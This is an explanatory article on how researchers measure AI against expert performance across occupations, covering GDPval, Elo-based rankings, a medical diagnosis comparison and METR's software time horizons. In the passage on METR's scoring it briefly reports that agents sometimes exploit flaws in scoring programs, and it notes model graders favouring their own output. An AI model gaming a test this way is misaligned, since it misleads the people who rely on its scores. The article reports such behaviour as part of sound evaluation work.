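# Measuring how close AI is to expert performance across occupations and domains

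## What is being measured, and why the order of arrival matters

Several research programmes measure how close AI systems are to expert performance, and whether they reach it in most fields at about the same time or in one field after another. Expert performance means the quality or success rate of people who do a task professionally, under conditions that each study states. Some researchers give an AI system and a professional the same assignment and ask other professionals which result is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations. Other researchers time people on tasks and use those times to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a running record of such estimates for software tasks.

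AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged", which makes it hard to put a single date on expert-level AI. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives the example of models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. As Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness*, by the time a very uneven system matches people at its worst task, its average and best performance will be far beyond theirs.

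People who disagree about how abruptly AI will transform the world have different reasons to care how close it is to expert performance in each field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp that expects AI to pass from human level to far beyond it over years, and another that expects AI to automate AI research and so compress years of progress into months or weeks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines the speed of this transition as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The two camps therefore disagree partly about how much time will separate the automation of different fields. The order also matters. In the summary *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects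 AI research to be automated before the wider economy, which shortens the transition because AI will already be speeding up its own development when it reaches the 20% threshold. One of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought rapid acceleration would become more likely as AI's abilities became less uneven, since a system could then improve itself in every necessary area. Whoever is right about speed, the likely order affects which preparations are worth making now, according to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025).

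### Level, rate and lag

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The level is AI's performance in a field on a given date, measured on a stated scale. The rate is how fast that level rises. The lag is how much later AI reaches a given level in one field than in another. Arrival is staggered when AI reaches expert performance in different fields at different times.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a scale puts expert performance at 100 points. In January 2027 AI stands at 80 points in bookkeeping and at 50 in contract drafting, and in both it gains 10 points a year. Bookkeeping reaches 100 in January 2029 and contract drafting in January 2032. The rates are identical and the lag is three years. When two fields share a constant rate and a common threshold,

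lag = difference in level ÷ rate,

which here is 30 ÷ 10. If progress in both fields ran at 30 points a year, the same difference in level would cost only one year. So a finding of equal rates does not settle whether fields arrive together: that depends on how far apart they stand and on how fast the common movement is. Unequal rates change the sum again. With bookkeeping still at 10 points a year and drafting at 15, drafting arrives around May 2030, and the lag shrinks to sixteen months.

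METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found something like the equal-rate case in real data, with similar trends at very different levels. A little earlier, in the comments under Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), one reader expected AI to improve more slowly on tests that track economic value closely. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that such tests would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates, even though Kwa's own preliminary data showed rates varying significantly.

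A single round of testing measures how well AI performs at one point in time, not how fast it is improving. MIT Sloan describes a study in which AI succeeded on fewer than half of text-based legal tasks but on more than 70% of those related to installation, maintenance and repair, and takes this to suggest that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations. The same figures could arise if AI had improved at the same rate in both fields from different starting points. Distinguishing between these explanations would require results from a second date.

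The staggered arrival of AI capabilities also has consequences for employment. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that highly uneven AI would tend to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. More even AI might change little until it became better value than human workers, and then replace them wholesale.

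### Four choices behind every measurement

Measuring AI against people requires choosing which tasks to use, which humans to compare with, who or what scores the work, and which scale to report the result on. Changing any of these choices can change a field's measured level even if the AI stays the same.

Researchers who want to test AI on tasks from across the economy can start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations and their tasks. It has data on 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements, according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*. Other researchers start from mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes separate tests for each.

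The choice of tasks can affect the result more than anything else. Ho relays Tamay Besiroglu's rough calculation that researchers using chess as their test in the early 1990s would have credited AI with hours or days of human-equivalent work. Choosing tasks that are easy to test introduces a subtler bias. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. AI can also do many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the whole job. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes AI that reduced twelve work-years of reviewing research to two days. The AI could find studies and extract their numbers, but a human expert still had to finish the job because it could not email authors for unpublished data.

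The scorer may be a computer program, a panel of professionals, a worker who would use the output, or another AI model. A program costs little to run and is consistent, but it checks only what its designers thought to specify. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when scorers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Professionals can weigh structure, style and relevance, but they disagree with one another.

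What counts as the AI also matters. Many current tests use agents, which are AI models that have tools and can take many steps on a task without help. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that the score then depends partly on the software around the model, much as a person might appear more intelligent with a calculator.

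### Which humans count as expert

The humans in a study fix what "expert level" means, and the possible yardsticks lie far apart.

Burnell and colleagues propose a broad comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group is suitable for measuring memory or attention, but it is little help in judging how well an AI drafts a contract, which most adults have never done. For that task, the nearest equivalent is the typical worker in the occupation. Some researchers would not call an AI that matches this worker expert. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a scale of AI performance in which "competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th.

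*Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes its scale from a 2023 proposal by Morris and others. The scale puts the typical skilled worker one level below expert.

The experienced professional is a higher standard. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and their professionals averaged fourteen. When AI work ties with theirs, "expert level" means an informed client would have no reason to prefer the human's version.

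METR's human testers are also skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task, as a new hire or freelance contractor would be. A two-hour task is one that such a person could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. An AI that reaches "expert level" by this measure therefore matches a capable outsider, but not necessarily a colleague who knows the files, the history and the people involved.

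The top specialist, at the far end of the scale, performs at the 99th percentile, better than almost everyone in the comparison group. A study needs many participants to locate that point, because in a sample of 100 skilled people it depends on one or two of them. Burnell and colleagues mention an even stronger test, matching the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

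Applying a stricter standard to every field makes all the arrival dates later, but using different standards for different fields can create or erase a lag between them. In the invented example, if researchers hold bookkeeping to a top-specialist standard of 130 points and leave contract drafting at 100, both arrive in January 2032. The three-year lag disappears even though the AI hasn't changed.

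Human results need the same scrutiny as the AI's. Ho notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. Some lacked the right expertise, some gave up out of boredom, and the pay scheme rewarded guessing quickly and quitting early. The AI would look too strong if compared with a bored contractor and too weak if compared with a professional who never fails.

Time limits can even reverse a ranking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an older result from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when given 32. For reasons like these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls on evaluators to state how many human participants there were, what qualifications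 they had, how they were recruited, and how their conditions differed from the AI's.

### Scales and log-odds

Researchers report results as success percentages, shares of comparisons won, task lengths, or distances from a human average. Percentages are the most familiar, but they distort changes near 0% and 100%. An AI that goes from 50% to 60% gains ten points, as does one that goes from 89% to 99%, but the second AI's failures fall from 11 in 100 to 1.

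Log-odds correct for this. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the chance of success. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 60% the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds 0.41; at 90% they are 9 and 2.2. Values below 50% are negative, so 10% is −2.2. The step from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41, and the step from 89% to 99% is worth 2.5. An AI that started at 50% and gained one unit of log-odds a year would reach 73% after one year, 88% after two and 95% after three. The percentage gains shrink although the rate is constant.

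A worked example from Morris and colleagues shows how much the scale matters. They compare two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on a 15-point mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. They express each score as the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) above or below the human average. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from the same scores.

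| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain in percentage points | Gain in human standard deviations | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest | 13.20 of 15 (88%) | 14.25 of 15 (95%) | 7 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Visual puzzles | 41% | 75% | 34 | 1.49 | 1.46 |

The gain on the puzzles is about five times the gain in mathematics when measured in percentage points or standard deviations, but only about one and a half times when measured in log-odds. Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration of method, and the human groups also differ, because the contest's entrants are treated as experts and the people who attempted the puzzles are not. Still, whether the two abilities appear to be improving at similar rates depends on the scale.

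Part of the discrepancy comes from the contest's ceiling. Even a perfect 15 would put a model only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. A test is saturated when it is so easy that it cannot separate the best models, and this alone can make progress in a field seem to stall. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model tests they examined in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They add that a human-level score is not itself a sign of saturation, because models that have passed the human mark may still differ measurably from one another.

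## Grading AI work against professionals' work, occupation by occupation

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the broadest comparison of finished work across occupations. Its graders did not know whether a person or an AI model had produced each piece of work.

### From nine sectors to 1,320 tasks

To choose occupations for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o classified each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations, which include software developers and audio and video technicians, earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Up to 40%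 of the work in each occupation can be non-digital, and GDPval leaves that part out.

Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, and those who got in had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task has a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a deliverable (the finished product). An AI model screened the drafts for obvious faults. At least three human reviewers, and five on average, then checked that each task resembled real work and that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. By the professionals' estimates, which reviewers checked, a task takes seven hours on average. A few very long projects raise that average, and half the tasks take four hours or less.

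The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three professionals grade each attempt, for nine grades per model per task. Graders read the request and reference files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained their rankings. This process took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

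One of these tasks appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models. The audio technician for a five-member touring band must draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram each venue uses to set up the stage. The band's two singers use in-ear monitors but also like to hear their voices through the loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, and needs a floor monitor at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plot must show all the microphones, amplifiers and monitors as icons, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and the numbered inputs and outputs listed at the top.

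A grader with experience of the same job would compare the AI's plot with the professional's. An attractive drawing with a missing connection box might lose to a plain one that a venue's crew could use as it stands. The win-or-tie rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Suppose the nine verdicts on one model are three wins, two ties and four losses. Its rate on this task would be 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. The headline figure is the average over all the tasks.

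### Why half is not parity

When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5, 34.1% for OpenAI's earlier o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the four. These figures include ties, although TechRadar describes them as the share of cases in which the AI did better than an expert. GDPval's public leaderboard reports the win rate and the wins-plus-ties rate separately, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

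Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of contracts, each with one draft by an AI and one by a lawyer. The AI wins 30 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but the lawyer's, counted from the other side, is 70%. Two equally good lawyers who tied just as often would each win 40 and lose 40, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. In general,

win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 + t) ÷ 2,

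where t is the share of ties. Parity falls at 50% only if graders never declare a tie.

Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won, regardless of how many ties there were. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons, so it lost 29.1%. GPT-5.2 therefore won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least 41.8% of the comparisons. The best reported result on these tasks probably went from below parity with professionals to above it in three months.

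Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a given rate is worth to a professional who tries the AI first and does the job personally if the result disappoints. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the time the AI takes, R the time needed to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough to keep, and H the time the professional would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as the professionals did. With w at 39%, however, the expected time comes to about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

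By this formula, trying an AI saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, because the time spent reviewing a failed attempt is wasted. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed its users down. If GPT-5.2's work took as long to produce and review as GPT-5's, its higher success rate would make the professional about 1.75 times as fast. The gain is modest because reviewing the AI's work takes nearly two hours.

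### Differences between occupations

The averages hide large differences between sectors and occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models approached parity with professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model had low rates in some other sectors. All the models did badly in some occupations, while several came close to the professionals in others. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.1 led in eight of the nine sectors.

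These differences are not reliable enough to show the order in which AI reaches expert level, because each occupation's rate comes from only five tasks. With nine verdicts per task, each model has 45 comparisons per occupation. If these were all independent, the standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) would be about 7 percentage points for a rate near 50%. But the nine verdicts on a task concern the same brief and the same professional's work, so they are not independent. If those nine always agreed, the standard error would be 22 points.

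Even on the more favourable assumption, luck alone would produce a gap of roughly 33 points between the best and worst of 44 occupations if an AI were equally good at all of them. Several models doing badly in the same occupation adds little evidence of a real weakness, because they all faced the same five tasks. Sector rates are more reliable than the ranking of individual occupations, since each rests on about 24 tasks and has a standard error of between 3 and 10 points.

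Did the occupations draw closer together as the average rose from 47.6% to 70.9%? An average cannot settle this, and even a full set of occupation rates could mislead if read as percentages. The rise in the average is worth almost exactly one unit of log-odds. Suppose every occupation had gained that much:

| Starting win-or-tie rate | Rate after a gain of one unit of log-odds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
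| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 92% |

The gap between the first two occupations would have grown from 30 points to 33, and the gap between the last two would have shrunk from 30 to 19, although all three improved equally. To detect real convergence, OpenAI would have to compare both models' occupation rates in log-odds, with many more than five tasks per occupation. Its more recent announcements put other tests first. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, opens with results in mathematics, abstract puzzles and cybersecurity, none of which measures performance by occupation.

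### How much graders agree

Professionals often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Opposite verdicts therefore give an agreement of 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss gives 0.5. Average agreement was 71%.

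Graders who answered at random, with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, would reach 52% agreement on this measure. The professionals reached about 71%, which is only 19 points above chance, while perfect agreement would have been 48 points above it.

Some of the disagreement must reflect taste, since graders weighed style and layout as well as accuracy. Any that reflects error pulls results towards 50%. Take a simplified case with no ties, where one deliverable really is better and each grader picks the wrong one 18% of the time. Two graders would then agree about 71% of the time. An AI whose work was really better in 20% of tasks would score 31%, and an AI whose work was always better would score only 82%. Grader error would therefore make a weak model look closer to professionals than it was, and would make very strong models hard to tell apart because their scores would bunch together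 below 82%.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to imitate the professional graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI describes this as only 5 percentage points below the agreement between humans, but it is 14 points above the 52% expected by chance, compared with 19 points for humans. The automated grader agreed least with people when judging OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, because some needed internet access and others needed programming languages it could not run. OpenAI offers it as a cheap approximation but still recommends human graders.

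### File formats, missing context and costly mistakes

GDPval tests both job knowledge and the ability to produce a presentable file. GPT-5 did best of all the models on plain text, but Claude Opus 4.1 beat it on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

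The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt taught GPT-5 nothing new about any occupation, so part of the performance gap between an occupation that produces memos and one that produces slides may come from file handling, which AI developers could improve quickly. The size of that part is hard to estimate because occupations that deliver plain text differ from the others in many ways besides format.

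A limit that is harder to fix is that no one can ask questions about the task. Each model receives the full brief at the start and submits its work once. Graders rated 89% of the briefs as well specified, probably a higher share than among the requests most workers get. Even so, the stage-plot brief puts the drum kit "center down stage", which in theatrical usage means the front, near the audience, an unusual place for drums. A working technician would call the band to check. When the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The professionals whose work it was compared with may have had an advantage here, since the tasks were based on jobs they already knew.

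Win-or-tie rates also count narrow and disastrous losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the deliverables that had lost for GPT-5. The experts most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred GPT-5's version, contrary to the original verdict. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, these figures imply that roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 2% were catastrophic. The exercise covered only GPT-5's losses, so there is no corresponding rate for professionals. The time-saving formula also leaves out the harm from such errors, which could outweigh the time saved if, for example, a firm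 lost a client.

OpenAI concedes most of these points. Its researchers call GDPval a limited first version that excludes physical work, proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge and communication between people. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprinted TechCrunch report, the company plans tests that cover more industries and interactive work. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, argued in the same report that people in these jobs can already hand some work to AI and spend the time on something more valuable. That claim is weaker than saying AI matches these professionals, and it fits the evidence better, provided that they check the AI's output.

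### Ranking models against one another

Expert grading is expensive, and a fixed human baseline becomes less useful once models beat it most of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis does something similar in GDPval-AA, its own version of the test. It runs each model as an agent on OpenAI's tasks, with a command line and a web browser, and compares the models' deliverables in blind pairs.

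The results are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Elo is a log-odds scale, with about 174 points to one unit of log-odds.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. None of the fifteen highest-rated entries came from OpenAI, which created the tasks.

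These ratings don't measure how close a model is to a professional. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's rating implies that it should beat that model about 82% of the time, but both could be far above or far below the typical professional. Including the professionals' deliverables as another contestant would solve the problem. But outside testers may not have those deliverables, because Patwardhan and colleagues mention only the release of the prompts and reference files.

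Ratings can also fall when a more capable model does less work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September on an earlier version of GDPval-AA, it rated the model about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, the older model should win about 56% of their comparisons. Yet GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two other tests of office work in the same review. It took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. It may have stopped refining its work too soon. The rating describes how a model behaves in a particular set-up, and may understate what it could do.

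Elo ratings can measure improvement. If Artificial Analysis rated models separately within each occupation, the growth in the top rating would show how fast AI was improving in accountancy and in nursing, without any human baseline. It would not show which of the two was closer to expert level. The rates would also need to be compared with care, because graders may agree less in some occupations, and the same real improvement would then raise the rating by fewer points.

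### Physicians and AI on the same cases

Medical diagnosis allows a more direct comparison, because a case has a correct answer and researchers can score the human and the AI separately. Microsoft made this comparison in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in. Physicians worked through the same kind of simulated case, also requesting information step by step.

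EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | not given |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the underlying language models rather than the simulated panel. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone, and MAI-DxO scored 85.5% at a slightly lower estimated cost for tests.

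The physicians' working conditions made a large difference. In the early version, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 generalists from the United States and Britain scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the *Science* study, physicians could use textbooks and online references, and this alone reduced the AI's lead on the hard cases from 61 points to 47. In practice, a generalist would probably refer such a patient to a specialist. Access to specialists might reduce the lead further, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams.

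The AI's lead also depended on the choice of cases. On the typical emergency cases it was 33 points, or about 1.5 in log-odds, compared with about 2.2 on the hard cases. The gap narrowed because the physicians did better on the typical cases, while the AI's score barely changed. A study that used only the hard cases would therefore have overstated the AI's lead in everyday medicine.

GDPval could not have shown this, because it compares the AI's work with a professional's without scoring the professional's work separately. An AI that wins 60% of comparisons with accountants might be doing excellent work or merely beating poor work. A low win rate in one occupation could mean that the AI was weak there or that the professionals were unusually strong. Win rates also don't show whether the work is good enough to use. MIT researchers asked workers that question directly, and others approach it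 by giving agents complete assignments. GDPval's advantage is that it can use one method across 44 occupations, because graders can say which of two marketing plans they prefer even though there is no single correct marketing plan.

Diagnosis is also only part of a physician's work. The simulated cases did not show whether patients would receive better treatment or recover more often. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and physicians will assess the same patients independently.

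## Estimating how long a software task AI can complete

METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. A win-or-tie rate stops being informative once an AI wins nearly every comparison, but the time horizon can still measure improvement as long as someone keeps building longer tasks.

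The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though people often think they mean the agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they look up less, often write a program in one go and produce code more quickly. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours, or fail at it within twenty minutes.

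### Building the tasks and timing people

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's suite for most of 2026, has 228 self-contained tasks, each scored by a program. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and five are research tasks from RE-Bench. The tasks in the suite take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor.

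A long task must be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR calls the people it times "baseliners." Most attended one of the world's 100 top-ranked universities. Those who attempt the software tasks have more experience than those who attempt the machine-learning or cybersecurity ones. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

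According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus $25 to $150 an hour in bonuses. One bonus rewards success in proportion to the time spent, and another goes to the person who finishes fastest. METR says this pushes the recorded times towards a lower bound. But the baseliners are unfamiliar with each project, which probably makes their times longer than a professional would need in an ordinary job.

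About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For example, successful times of one, two and eight hours give a task length of 2.5 hours, while their ordinary average is 3.7 hours.

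METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks in its suite that have no usable human time, either because nobody attempted them or because too few people succeeded. Most of these are longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured lengths, which leaves 66 of the 162 tasks in those two sets (41%) without one. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. The task lengths are therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, where the best models now fail.

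### From passes and failures to a horizon

To test a model, METR gives it a scaffold, software that supplies tools and lets the model act step by step. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then run the agent several times on each task in a larger test set. The usual number of runs per task is six according to METR's methods page and eight according to its March 2026 note on modelling choices. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers inspect runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring program, and change the score if it did.

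METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × ln(h ÷ t).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. On the right, h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length h has log-odds of 0, which means a 50% chance of success. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.69 × β, and each tenfold increase lowers them by 2.3 × β.

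A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the estimate, METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen tasks in one family count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest published horizon in March 2026, makes a convenient worked example. Its h was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, was a little over an hour. Success four times in five means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula gives

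80% time horizon = h ÷ 4^(1 ÷ β).

A β of about 0.6 fits both figures, since 4^(1 ÷ 0.6) is about 10 and 719 ÷ 10 is about 71 minutes. For a two-hour task, ln(719 ÷ 120) is 1.79, and multiplying by 0.6 gives log-odds of 1.07. That means odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 75% chance of success. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
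|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.95 | 98% |
| 2 hours | 1.07 | 75% |
| 8 hours | 0.24 | 56% |
| 24 hours | −0.42 | 40% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. It predicts that Opus 4.6 has a 40% chance of completing work that takes a person 24 hours, and a 2% chance of failing a task that takes a person one minute.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, some of which the model completes much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could rely on GPT-5 for some two-hour tasks and would never give it others.

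The curve also compares different tasks, so it does not show what happens during a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that time-horizon curves alone cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works. Repeated runs of the same task can help answer that question.

To report a stricter figure, such as a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a single faulty task could change the result. METR estimates the uncertainty in its published figures by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

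### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where equal distances represent equal multiples. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in m months,

doubling time = m × ln 2 ÷ ln(h₂ ÷ h₁).

A doubling time calculated from only two models can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The formula gives a doubling time of two months, much shorter than METR has found over any long period. Fitting a line through many models smooths out such jumps.

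Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the steady growth is not a product of the curve fitting. METR compared several kinds of trend for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. Exponential growth fitted much better than either linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

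Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models soon reached horizons so long that METR had few tasks of that length. The estimates in the table come from METR's pages, except for two. The GPT-4 figure is from Nguyen and Fithian, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figure is from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein.

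| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. METR changed its task suite in that time, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the growth is far too large for the change of suite to explain.

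METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it published the result in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes about half of the longest tasks, estimating its horizon requires extending the fitted curve beyond the data. METR could therefore say with some confidence only that the model's horizon was longer than most of the tasks in its suite.

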